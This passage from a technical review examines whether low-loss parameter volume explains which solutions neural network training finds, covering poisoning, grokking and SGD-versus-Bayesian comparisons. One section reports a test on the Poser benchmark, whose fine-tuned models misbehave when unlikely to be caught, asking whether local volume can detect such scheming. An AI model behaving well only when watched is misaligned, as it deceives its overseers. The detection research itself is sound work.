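The estimate may be far too low, but it is very unlikely to be far too high. Because it is unbiased and never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of it exceeding the true volume by a factor of $10^m$ or more is at most $10^{-m}$. An overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude is practically impossible, and it would hardly matter when the estimates involve millions of orders of magnitude. So if two unbiased methods give different estimates for the same neighborhood, the larger one is almost certainly more accurate.

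### Sampling the long directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose use importance sampling, which draws the important cases more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. They multiply a random unit vector $u$ by a matrix $P$, called a preconditioner, which stretches space along the directions they expect to be long. They measure the distance $r$ in the direction of the resulting vector, $v = Pu$, and average $(r/|v|)^n$ instead of $r^n$. The average is still unbiased as long as $P$ preserves volume.

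For the ellipsoid, the best $P$ multiplies the long axes by $\sqrt{10}$ and divides the short ones by $\sqrt{10}$. Then $r/|v|$ equals $\sqrt{10}$ in every direction, so a single sample gives $(\sqrt{10})^{1000} = 10^{500}$, the exact answer.

The shape of a real neighborhood is unknown, so the preconditioner has to use local information. One option is the Hessian, the matrix of the cost's curvatures at the anchor, but its $n^2$ entries are too many for a large network. Another option, which takes less computation, is the Hessian's diagonal, the curvature along each weight. For the largest networks, Scherlis and Belrose use the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam training method already keeps for each weight.

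Scherlis and Belrose compared these options on a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, using 3,000 directions for each option. The Hessian's diagonal and Adam's averages gave much larger estimates than plain sampling. Surprisingly, the full Hessian gave almost no improvement. They suggest that the flattest directions at the anchor might be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the neighborhood, but they can't explain why ignoring the off-diagonal entries helps so much.

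A preconditioner may also suit one network better than another, which would distort a comparison between them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore give the estimates without preconditioning as well.

### A poisoned image classifier and a language model

The second test used ConvNeXt V2 Atto, a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR10. Scherlis and Belrose trained one version normally and another with Huang and colleagues' poisoned loss. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without the preconditioner. They measured this on test images outside the poison set, so they could detect the difference without the examples that the network had learned to get wrong. They reported that the difference was also visible on clean training images, where both networks behave alike.

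Earlier in training, until about step 30,000, the poisoned network had the larger volume. During that period the poison only slowed its learning, and its loss was worse than the normal network's on the training, validation and poison sets. Its volume fell below the normal network's at about the time its validation loss began to diverge strongly from its loss on the poison set.

Local volume generally shrinks as a network learns, whether or not what it learns is useful. A small volume therefore doesn't by itself indicate poor generalization, and it makes sense to compare volumes only between networks that fit their training data about equally well.

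The third network was Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. Its local volume dropped rapidly at the start of training and then declined smoothly. For the trained model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of drawing a network from its neighborhood at random is about

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times 10^{8}}}.$$

The researchers compared outputs on 20 text sequences with a total of 10,926 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Preconditioning gave a clearly larger estimate than plain sampling, and the gap was so wide that more plain samples would probably never have closed it. Nobody knows how far the preconditioned estimate still is from the true value.

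### Volume as description length

The number of bits needed to pick out a neighborhood is $-\log_2$ of its probability. For example, a neighborhood with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A wide neighborhood takes fewer bits than a narrow one because the weights don't have to be specified as precisely.

Local volume is connected to the minimum description length principle, which favors the model with the shortest total description of itself and the data. If two networks fit the training data equally well, the one with the larger neighborhood has the shorter description, so according to the principle it should generalize better. A poisoned network has to store wrong answers as well as right ones, so we expect its description to be longer.

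For Pythia 31M, the estimate comes to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Storing every weight as an ordinary 32-bit number would take fewer bits, so the estimate is a very loose upper limit on the information in the network. Either the volume estimate is still far too low, or the trained weights lie far out in the tails of the Gaussian starting distribution, where there is very little probability, or both.

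### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function, uses a related measure called the local learning coefficient (LLC). Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, describe it as the rate at which the low-loss volume near a minimum shrinks when the limit on the loss becomes stricter:

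$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1} \quad\text{as } \epsilon \to 0.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and the whole number $m$ contributes a smaller correction. If the loss rises quadratically in all $n$ directions, the width in each direction is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $V$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{n/2}$ and $\lambda = n/2$. In the simplest case, each direction in which the loss is constant lowers $\lambda$ by one half.

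Local volume includes the constant $c$, whereas the LLC ignores it. If all the radii are proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, a unit ball and the ellipsoid with radii 1 and 10 both have $\lambda = 500$, although their volumes differ by a factor of $10^{500}$. The advantage of ignoring $c$ is that the LLC doesn't change under smooth changes of coordinates, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains. The rescaling that multiplied the plain volume of the 7-bit network's neighborhood by $10^{-385}$ would not change its LLC.

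According to *Patterning* (2026), the LLC determines which of several solutions with equal loss the Bayesian posterior favors. The posterior is the distribution that weights each setting by its starting probability and its fit to the data. This result holds as the amount of data goes to infinity, but with finite data the constant factor in the volume can matter more than the LLC. Suppose one solution has volume $10^{-9}\epsilon^{10}$ and another has volume $\epsilon^{11}$, where the relevant limit $\epsilon$ is one divided by the number of training examples. The first solution has the lower LLC, but it has the larger volume only with more than a billion examples.

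Researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the minimum, using gradient steps with added noise and a pull back toward the starting point. They then measure how far the average loss of these samples exceeds the loss at the minimum. This excess is larger when the loss rises in more directions. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five sampling methods on linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which the true LLC is known. Every method could get the right answer on average with some step size, but those that adjust the step for each weight were more dependable. No theory yet explains why these methods work on such networks.

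Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, checked the LLC against compression. They rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of values a model needed rose linearly with its estimated LLC, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. This supports the idea that low-loss volume reflects how much information a network holds. Urdshals and colleagues warn that LLC estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values.

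When Scherlis and Belrose varied the limit $\epsilon$ on KL divergence, local volume scaled roughly as $\epsilon^{n/2}$, as it would in a quadratic bowl with no perfectly flat directions. Studies of the LLC find lower exponents. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the difference to their use of KL divergence instead of loss, or to the Gaussian, which cuts off flat directions. Their sampling method may also contribute. A random direction is almost never exactly flat, so the distance to the limit along it usually grows as $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and the volume estimate from each sample scales as $\epsilon^{n/2}$ even if the true volume does not.

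### What volume would have to predict

Scherlis and Belrose use a quadratic loss to explain why they doubt the strong volume hypothesis, in which the density of trained weights is proportional to $\rho(\theta)e^{-L(\theta)}$.

A model with two weights and loss $L = \tfrac12(\theta_1^2 + 4\theta_2^2)$ has four times as much curvature in the second direction as in the first. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the strong hypothesis predicts final standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.45, a ratio of 1.6. Gradient descent in very small steps shrinks the starting standard deviations to $e^{-t}$ and $e^{-4t}$ after time $t$. At $t=1$ these are 0.37 and 0.018, a ratio of 20, and the ratio keeps growing. Adding equal noise in all directions would eventually produce a distribution that depends on the loss in the right way, but the noise in SGD is stronger in steeper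 directions.

This failure concerns the distribution of weights within a single basin. The basin version of the hypothesis only compares regions. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions with low training loss, one with good test performance and one with bad. Then

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log\frac{\bar f(A)}{\bar f(B)}.$$

The left side contains the probabilities that training ends in each region. $\mu_0$ is the probability of drawing a region at the start, and $\bar f$ is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density inside it. The strong hypothesis implies that the last term is zero when the training losses are equal. The basin hypothesis requires only that the volume term be larger than the last term.

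The enormous volume ratios don't establish this by themselves, because the density ratio can be enormous too. In a network with 3.4 million weights, if training squeezed the weights 1 percent more tightly in every direction in $B$ than in $A$, the density ratio would change by a factor of about $10^{14{,}700}$. Scherlis and Belrose did not measure the density ratio, and they measured the neighborhoods of individual networks, not whole regions like $A$ and $B$. They call their results "broadly consistent" with the volume hypothesis and say that confirming or refuting any specific version will take more research.

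They suggest a more direct test that measures the set of starting points from which training leads to a given behavior. The probability of that set would be almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behavior.

### Later tests of local volume

In 2025, EleutherAI tried to use local volume to predict how different architectures learn. Its researchers measured randomly initialized networks that varied in depth, weight scale and the function inside each unit. They expected deeper networks and larger weights to give more complex functions and therefore smaller volumes, but this didn't happen. They then trained networks on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Volumes generally fell during training, but networks with similar volumes could learn quite differently.

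Scherlis and Belrose also hoped that local volume might one day help detect scheming, backdoors and other hidden behavior, but they did not test this in their paper. They thought a model engaged in elaborate strategic reasoning might depend on more precise weights, so that small changes would disrupt its behavior more. EleutherAI later tested the idea on *Poser*, a benchmark of 324 pairs of language models fine-tuned on role-play scenarios. One model in each pair behaves well throughout, and the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught. The task is to identify the misbehaving model using only inputs on which both behave the same.

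EleutherAI found that random changes to the models' internal activations distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones, as the original benchmark study had reported. Random changes to the weights, whose effects local volume measures, did not distinguish them well. On average, the weight changes altered the misaligned models' behavior slightly less than the aligned models' behavior, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

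A second test asked whether small local volumes could identify anomalous inputs. Local volume scored 0.38, and the best method based on activations scored 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. EleutherAI then stopped pursuing this use. The result counts against local volume as a practical detector, but it doesn't show how much of parameter space schemers occupy, because the misaligned models in *Poser* came from deliberate fine-tuning and the test compared individual models instead of measuring all the weights that would produce each kind of behavior.

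## Solutions learned from more data have smaller volume

Poisoned networks have smaller volumes than ordinary ones and generalize worse. This is consistent with two claims, that training tends to find minima with large volumes and that minima with large volumes generalize better. Separating the claims requires networks that generalize better than the ordinary ones. Fan and colleagues obtained them by training on more correctly labeled data. They wanted to explain why training on a small dataset never produces a network as good as one trained on a large dataset, even though the better network also fits the small dataset.

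### Measuring better networks on a small dataset

A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images has a loss near zero on a sample of 60 of them (0.1 percent), so its weights are also a minimum of the loss on that small dataset. Training on the 60 images alone never reaches these weights, but we can still measure the volume of the region around them where the loss on the 60 images stays below a limit. We can then compare this volume with that of a network trained only on the 60. Volume is always relative to a dataset, so the same weights can have a large volume on one and none on another.

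Fan and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' method of random directions, with a loss limit of 0.1 and 500 directions per network. They repeated the experiments with several seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the choice of training examples. To reduce the problem of rescaled weights, they scaled each random direction to match the size of the weights in each layer.

Fan and colleagues first repeated the poisoning experiment with 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR10 images as the clean data. Adding wrongly labelled images equal to only about 3 percent of the clean data, or about 180 images for MNIST, made the volume noticeably smaller. On CIFAR10, however, light poisoning didn't reduce the volume for some seeds. They attribute this to errors in the volume estimate and to the low test accuracy on CIFAR10. Low test accuracy is a plausible reason, because a network that already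 gets most new images wrong has less room to get worse.

Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, found a similar result with a different method. They trained networks with 2,461 weights to tell odd digits from even ones on 512 shrunken MNIST images, flipping each label with a probability between 0 and 0.5. They then estimated how much low-loss volume lies at each distance from the trained network. The more labels they flipped, the more steeply this volume fell near the network. This supports the general idea that irregular labels require more precise weights. It doesn't directly replicate the result from Fan and colleagues, who measured poisoned networks on clean examples, because Bae and Jeong measured each network on its own flipped labels.

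### Better networks in smaller basins

On the 60 MNIST images, the network trained on those images alone had the largest volume and the lowest test accuracy, 67.5 percent. The network trained on all 60,000 images had a much smaller volume and reached 97.7 percent. On CIFAR10, the network trained on less data again had the larger volume, with a test accuracy of 19.7 percent compared with 52.8 percent for the network trained on more. The ordering was the same on the swiss roll and in modular arithmetic, though the volumes were closer together on the swiss roll.

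This supports the first claim and contradicts the second. Training found the minimum with the larger volume, but a much better minimum had a smaller volume.

The ordering on MNIST doesn't depend on a few unusual directions. The network trained on 60 images usually had the largest distance to the edge of its basin, whether Fan and colleagues compared the maximum, average or minimum distance. The main trends also held with a stricter loss limit, 50 directions instead of 500, a deeper network, plain SGD and unscaled directions.

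These checks don't remove the bias that Scherlis and Belrose found, because it affects every random direction. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 2 would look larger in every sampled direction than the ellipsoid with radii 1 and 10, although the ellipsoid has about $10^{199}$ times the ball's volume. If the networks trained on more data had a few thousand very long directions that the others lacked, the true order of the volumes could differ from the measured one. Fan and colleagues did not use the preconditioned estimate, which might have revealed such directions.

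Another possible explanation is that a network trained on only the 60 images fits them more confidently. Their loss would then start lower and take longer to reach the limit. Part of the difference in volume could come from these wider margins rather than from the kind of function the network has learned.

### How volume shrinks as data grows

On MNIST and CIFAR10, the network trained on a given dataset had a larger volume on it than networks trained on more data, at every dataset size. When Fan and colleagues added examples that a network had not seen in training, its volume shrank quickly, often to zero because the loss was above the limit even at the trained weights. In their account, more data leads to better networks because the new examples eliminate the large basins that training used to find, and a basin that was relatively small before is now the largest one left.

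The volume of the minimum that training finds also shrinks as the dataset grows. If $D$ is the number of training examples and $r_{\max}$ the longest of the sampled distances to the edge of the basin, the measurements roughly follow a power law,

$$r_{\max} \propto D^{\alpha},$$

with a negative exponent $\alpha$. The law held over about three orders of magnitude in dataset size. In the table, the change in radius follows from the exponent, since ten times more data multiplies the radius by $10^{\alpha}$.

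| Dataset and network | Exponent $\alpha$ | Change in radius with 10 times more data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data | Test accuracy, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | −34% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | −18% | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | −0.34 | −54% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | −0.23 | −42% | 23.0% | 75.5% |
| Fashion MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | −58% | 63.9% | 88.2% |

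These modest changes in radius correspond to enormous changes in volume. The fully connected MNIST network has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, so it has 235,146 weights if it takes 784 pixel values and returns ten scores. With that many weights, ten times more data divides the volume by about $10^{43{,}000}$.

On both MNIST and CIFAR10, the convolutional network generalized better than the fully connected one, and its basins shrank less as the training set grew. Fan and colleagues suggest that with a well-suited architecture, the loss on a small dataset resembles the loss on all the data, so new examples change it less. The exponents also depend on how they are measured. For the fully connected MNIST network, using a loss limit of 0.01 changed the exponent from −0.18 to −0.26, and leaving the directions unscaled changed it to −0.09. The second change is as large as the difference between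 the two architectures, so only exponents measured in the same way are comparable.

Wrongly labelled examples reduced the volume much more than the same number of correctly labelled ones, which suggests that most sharp, small-volume minima are bad and only a few are very good. For a fixed dataset, larger volumes tended to go with better test accuracy. Training with small batches increased both, as did sharpness-aware minimization, a version of gradient descent that minimizes the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights.

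The relation between flatness and generalization therefore depends on how the compared networks came to differ. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) also found exceptions in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, where sharper minima in several cases had lower error on data from a different source than the training set. Mason-Williams (2025) argues in *A Function Centric Perspective On Flat and Sharp Minima* that the complexity of the learned function shapes the minimum more than flatness alone does, and that regularization can lead to sharper minima that suit the task better.

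### What a large volume indicates

In the 7-bit network with one layer of 40 units, a wrong function can have a larger volume than the target function. Each idle unit has eight free numbers, which multiply the number of settings by $3^8 = 6{,}561$. Suppose the target needs six units, and a wrong function that needs only five gives the same answers on the first ten training examples. The wrong function leaves one more unit idle, but the target has 35 times as many ways to place its units among the 40, so on this rough count the wrong function has about $6{,}561/35 \approx 190$ times as many settings. A random draw that fits the ten examples is therefore much more likely to give the wrong function than the target. If the two functions differ on the eleventh example, adding that example rules out the wrong function. The same number of settings still compute the target, but they make up a larger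 share of the remaining volume.

A large volume thus shows that the architecture and the data so far favor a solution, but that solution may not compute the function the designer wants. Many ways of classifying digits fit the 60 images, and the ones with the largest volume get about a third of new images wrong. The better network has to encode distinctions that the 60 images don't require, so its weights must be set more precisely.

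This also limits what we can learn from the poisoning experiments about bad solutions in general. A poisoned network has to fit a set of wrong answers in addition to the training data, which reduces its volume. The network trained on 60 images makes mistakes that its data didn't rule out, and making them required no extra precision. The small volume of poisoned networks is therefore no evidence that networks like this one also have small volumes.

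### Exceptions in two toy problems

On the swiss roll and in modular arithmetic, the pattern did not hold for large enough datasets. Volume no longer followed a power law, and the network trained on a given dataset sometimes had a smaller volume on that dataset than networks trained on more data. Training on these problems therefore did not always reach the largest of the minima that Fan and colleagues measured.

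The differences were small compared with those on images and about as large as the variation between seeds. On the swiss roll, the choice of loss limit could also change which minimum appeared to have the larger volume. These cases are therefore weak evidence against a preference for large volumes.

### Volume during grokking

Networks trained on modular arithmetic also show grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect. Fan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on about a third of the problems in arithmetic modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose greatly and volume fell substantially. Volume declined steadily, even during the long period when test accuracy stayed flat. Training an MNIST network for longer barely changed its volume or accuracy.

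They interpret this as another case in which training reaches the larger basin first because it is easier to find, while the better solution lies in a smaller basin. Earlier work found that networks that have grokked use a simple method based on the cyclic structure of the problem and are easier to compress. If so, a simple function can have a small local volume, which weakens the link between volume and description length.

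Other measures give the opposite result. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated the local learning coefficient. A lower coefficient means that low-loss volume shrinks more slowly as the loss limit tightens. The coefficient grew linearly with the modulus in networks that had learned modular addition, but roughly quadratically in networks that had memorized a random operation, as the number of answers to memorize does. However, the memorizing networks were trained on different data, so this doesn't compare two solutions to the same problem.

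*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tracks individual networks as they train on addition modulo 53, with 100 seeds. The coefficient rose to a peak while the networks were memorizing, then fell as accuracy on unseen problems rose. The paper interprets this as a move from a memorizing basin to a generalizing one with more low-loss volume. Its theory doesn't straightforwardly predict the fall. The general formula for the generalizing network gives a higher coefficient than the upper bound for the memorizing network, a bound that treats the first layer's weights as fixed. The order can reverse only if the trained network effectively uses just a fraction of its units.

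A third measure, relative flatness, combines the curvature of the loss with the size of the weights so that rescaling units doesn't affect it. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) measured it in the next-to-last layer of a small transformer as it learned modular arithmetic. The network became flatter just as it began to generalize. Penalizing flatness during training also delayed generalization, even on ordinary image tasks such as CIFAR10. This is stronger evidence than a correlation over time, although the penalty could slow learning in other ways.

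The disagreement may arise partly because estimates from random directions depend mostly on the steep directions, while the learning coefficient depends heavily on how many directions are flat. In the basin-selection experiments, the coefficient kept falling late in training while the total curvature rose, so a network can evidently gain flat directions and become steeper in the others. But both measures fell during the transition to generalization, so this explanation doesn't fully account for the shrinking volumes that Fan and colleagues found. It remains unclear whether a network enters a larger or smaller basin when it groks.

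### Many small minima

Fan and colleagues defend the volume hypothesis against the exceptions they found by arguing that many small minima can add up to a large volume. This is logically sound, but it can require a very large number of small minima. Their swiss-roll network has five hidden layers of 32 units and about 4,400 weights. If the minima that training finds are 1 percent narrower in every direction than the alternatives, there must be about $10^{19}$ times as many of them to match the alternatives' total volume. Fan and colleagues observe that the differences in volume are small, but they don't estimate how many minima of each kind there are.

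Without such an estimate, measuring individual minima can't refute the hypothesis. If the trained minimum is larger than the alternatives, that supports the hypothesis. If it is smaller, the hypothesis could still be true, because an unknown number of similar minima could add up to a larger total volume. The measurements do test the narrower claim that training finds individually large minima. The results supported that claim on the image datasets and were mixed on the toy problems.

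Testing the claim about total volume requires measuring that total. Pakman and colleagues define the hypothesis in terms of total volume from the start, and *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) measures totals for networks that grok. Zhang, Shang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on half of all the problems in arithmetic modulo 67. They then estimated how much of parameter space, within fixed bounds on the weights, belongs to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Their method moves the weights like particles in a simulation and pushes them away from combinations they have already visited, so that it also samples rare ones.

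For $x+y$ and $x^2+y$, most of the volume at low training loss belonged to networks that generalized well, as the defense requires. If the generalizing minima in this transformer are individually small, as they seem to be in Fan and colleagues' network, there must be enough of them for their total volume to exceed that of the memorizing minima. However, the two studies used different networks, so their results can't simply be combined.

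The same measurements are evidence against using volume to predict which solutions training finds first. AdamW, a common training method, initially reached memorizing solutions, although these occupied much less of the total volume than generalizing ones. Zhang, Shang and colleagues found no region of unusually low volume that the weights had to cross to reach the generalizing solutions. They think generalization is delayed because training lowers the loss so quickly that the gradients become tiny before the weights have explored much of the space. When they held the overall size of the weights constant, grokking largely disappeared, and AdamW came close to the test accuracy that had the most volume.

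They also tried $x^3+xy^2+y$, which the transformer could not learn from the training examples. Most of the volume at low training loss belonged to networks that failed on the test problems. Some settings reached a test accuracy of about 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for guessing, but they did not make up most of that volume.

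## Whether SGD and random sampling find the same functions

Researchers can also measure volume one function at a time by estimating $P(f)$, the probability that random weights compute the function $f$. If volume determines which function training finds, SGD should find each function that fits the training data about as often as random sampling does. A group at the University of Oxford tested this in a series of papers between 2018 and 2025.

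### Probability falls with complexity

Valle Pérez and colleagues began with the 7-bit network that has two layers of 40 units. For each random draw of the weights, they wrote down the network's answers on all 128 inputs as a string of zeros and ones, and they counted how often each string came up. When they ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probability of the function at rank $r$ closely followed

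$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

The formula has no adjustable constants. It predicts that the most common function appears in about one draw in 89 and the millionth most common in about one in 89 million. Extended to all $2^{128}$ functions, it gives the range of 39 orders of magnitude mentioned earlier. It also implies that the $2^{64}$ most common functions, a fraction $5\times10^{-20}$ of the total, account for about half of the probability.

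Valle Pérez and colleagues then compared each function's probability with its Lempel–Ziv complexity. This measure counts the distinct patterns needed to build the string from start to end, much as a file compressor does. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, and a typical random string scores high. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression that computes the function, also correlated with probability.

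There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose a function has a probability of at least $2^{-10}$. At most 1,024 functions can be that probable, so a description of the network plus a ten-bit number is enough to pick this one out. A very probable function must therefore have a short description. A computable version of this reasoning gives the bound

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the function's estimated complexity and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function.

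The bound doesn't show that networks are biased, because a uniform distribution satisfies it too. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that the bound implies only that any bias must favor simplicity. The paper also proves that a single unit with no constant term is biased. When its weights are random, every possible number of yes answers is equally likely. With 7 binary inputs, that number ranges from 0 to 127, so the function that always answers no comes up on average once in 128 draws. If all Boolean functions were equally likely, it would come up once in $2^{128}$.

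The bound also does not imply that every simple function is probable. According to *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018), randomly drawn deep networks tend to give functions whose output stays the same under large changes to the input. Such functions are simple, but parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the input bits are 1, is also easy to describe, and its output changes whenever any single input bit changes.

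### Comparing training with sampling

The Oxford group's main test is Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They compare two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits a training set $S$. One is $P_{\text{SGD}}(f\mid S)$, the chance that a network computes $f$ after SGD has trained it from random starting weights until it classifies all of $S$ correctly. The other is the chance that randomly drawn weights compute $f$, given that they fit $S$:

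$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

Here $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit, and the subscript stands for "Bayesian". Conditioning on the training data gives functions that don't fit a probability of zero and leaves the ratios between the other functions' probabilities unchanged, so any simplicity bias in $P(f)$ carries over.

To estimate these probabilities, Mingard and colleagues had to see the same function many times. They therefore treated two networks as computing the same function if both networks gave the same labels to a small test set, usually of 100 images. In their main experiment, the networks classified MNIST digits as odd or even, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, possible labelings of the 100 test images.

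To estimate $P_{\text{SGD}}$, Mingard and colleagues trained between ten thousand and a million networks, each from fresh random weights. They stopped training each network after the first pass through the data that ended with perfect training accuracy, then counted how often each labeling appeared.

Mingard and colleagues couldn't estimate $P_B$ in the same way, because random weights would practically never fit 10,000 training images. Instead they used a Gaussian process, which describes the distribution of outputs from an infinitely wide network with random weights. Each unit adds up many random contributions, so as the layers get wider, the outputs on any fixed set of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines the correlations. They used the exact formula for conditioning a Gaussian on known values to condition on the training labels, then drew outputs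 for the test images and gave positive outputs one label and the rest the other. The formula requires numerical targets, so they set the labels to +1 and −1 and trained the networks with squared error. For cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classification, they needed a further approximation.

The main comparison used a million training runs of a fully connected network with two layers of 1,024 units, and a million samples from the Gaussian process. The trained networks misclassified 1.88 percent of the test images on average, and the samples misclassified 1.61 percent. The two methods had 913 labelings in common, which made up 97.7 percent of the probability under SGD and 99.96 percent under sampling. A few tens of labelings, the same ones for both methods, held 90 percent of the probability. For these labelings, the two probability estimates usually agreed to within a factor of ten.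 By comparison, the average probability of a labeling is about $10^{-30}$.

The match is a little less remarkable than it seems, because Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent. Each distribution over $10^{30}$ labelings therefore depends mostly on 100 numbers, the method's error rates on each of the 100 test images. Any two methods that tend to misclassify the same badly written digits will give similar probabilities to most of the labelings.

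But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee this much overlap. Mingard and colleagues also tried the neural tangent kernel, an approximation to gradient descent in an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps. Its error was 1.69 percent, between those of SGD and the Gaussian process. The labelings in ten million samples from it made up only 65.8 percent of the probability under SGD. On this task, random sampling predicted the behavior of trained networks better than this approximation to gradient descent did.

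The correlation was also strong when Mingard and colleagues used Adam to train convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothing. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image, made the most accurate labeling more probable under both training and sampling. The correlation was reasonable for a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, using 45,000 reviews for training and 50 for testing. On a small set of radar measurements with 301 training examples, training did slightly better than sampling, with an error of 4.59 percent compared with 5.41 percent for sampling.

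### Where training and sampling differ

Volume doesn't depend on how a network is trained, so it can't explain effects of the training settings. Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with Adam and cross-entropy loss at three batch sizes. The test error was 1.13 percent with batches of 32, 2.20 percent with 128 and 2.67 percent with 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14 percent.

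Mingard and colleagues mainly ask why the error is 1 or 2 percent rather than the 50 percent expected from counting functions, although the difference between 1 and 2 percent matters a great deal to anyone building a classifier. They conclude that volume accounts for most of the gap from 50 percent, and that training settings make smaller adjustments.

The largest disagreement appeared when 20 percent of the MNIST training labels were replaced with random ones. Trained networks then had an average error of 13.4 percent on 50 test images, compared with 5.8 percent for the Gaussian process. The labelings that both methods found still accounted for 99.3 percent of the probability under sampling, but only 24.3 percent under training. Training found nearly all the labelings that sampling favored, but also many others that sampling rarely or never produced.

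Mingard and colleagues had a reason to expect this. They distinguish the volume of weights that compute a function from its basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to that function. The two can differ, but if volumes vary by many orders of magnitude, they will probably outweigh everything else that affects the basins, so the two should at least correlate. With random labels, the functions that fit the data are closer in volume, so the other influences matter more. By this reasoning, volume is a good guide to training only when one kind of solution has overwhelmingly more of it than the others.

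The evolution of RNA shows a similar pattern. RNA can fold into many shapes, and far more genetic sequences produce some shapes than others. Random sampling of sequences predicts fairly well which shapes evolution has produced, although evolution doesn't sample sequences at random. One explanation is that a search tends to find common outcomes first and may stop there. Mingard and colleagues stopped training as soon as the network fit the data, so they think this kind of search could be a better analogy for their networks than theories in which training explores the weights until it settles into a stable distribution.

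The correlation between $P_B$ and $P_{\text{SGD}}$ was much tighter with 20,000 training images than with 1,000.

Training runs can't show whether SGD and random sampling agree on very improbable functions, because even a million runs can't confirm probabilities far below one in a million. The Gaussian process assigns a probability to any labeling, however inaccurate, and on MNIST this probability fell roughly exponentially with the number of errors. Mingard and colleagues only conjecture that SGD follows the same pattern for functions with many errors.

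### The infinite-width approximation

The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Pakman and colleagues object that the comparison therefore doesn't directly apply to networks of practical size.

Valle Pérez and colleagues had already tested the Gaussian process approximation by drawing random weights ten million times for a network with two layers of 784 units and recording its labels for ten MNIST images. The frequencies of the labelings agreed very closely with the approximation. This supports using it for $P(f)$ on a handful of images. But ten images have only 1,024 labelings, and $P_B$ depends on how random networks behave in the extremely rare cases where they fit 10,000 images. An approximation that is accurate for common outcomes can still be wrong about the relative probabilities of very rare ones. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues found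 larger differences between trained and Bayesian networks in 2020, when they sampled networks of finite width instead.

Another difficulty is that the Gaussian process leaves out feature learning, in which a network's hidden layers adapt to the data. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues say that feature learning probably helps explain why neural networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also think much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from biases that the training method adds to the simplicity bias of random weights. The close match on odd and even digits is therefore weak evidence about large language models.

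### Weakening the simplicity bias

That paper, published in 2025, also contains an experiment that doesn't need infinite width. Mingard and colleagues returned to the 7-bit problem with a tanh network of ten layers, 40 units wide, and estimated its prior by drawing the weights of the actual network $10^8$ times. They grouped functions by complexity and predicted the complexity $K$ that training on $m$ examples would reach:

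$$P(K\mid S) \propto P(K)\,\bigl(1-\epsilon(K)\bigr)^m.$$

$P(K)$ is the total probability of all functions with complexity $K$, and $\epsilon(K)$ is the error rate of the best functions at that complexity. The last factor is the chance that such a function fits the training set. For example, a function that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 random examples.

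In this small network, a prior measured on random weights predicted the main trends in what a variant of SGD found, for three target functions and several training set sizes. This test is coarser than the one on MNIST because it compares levels of complexity rather than individual functions.

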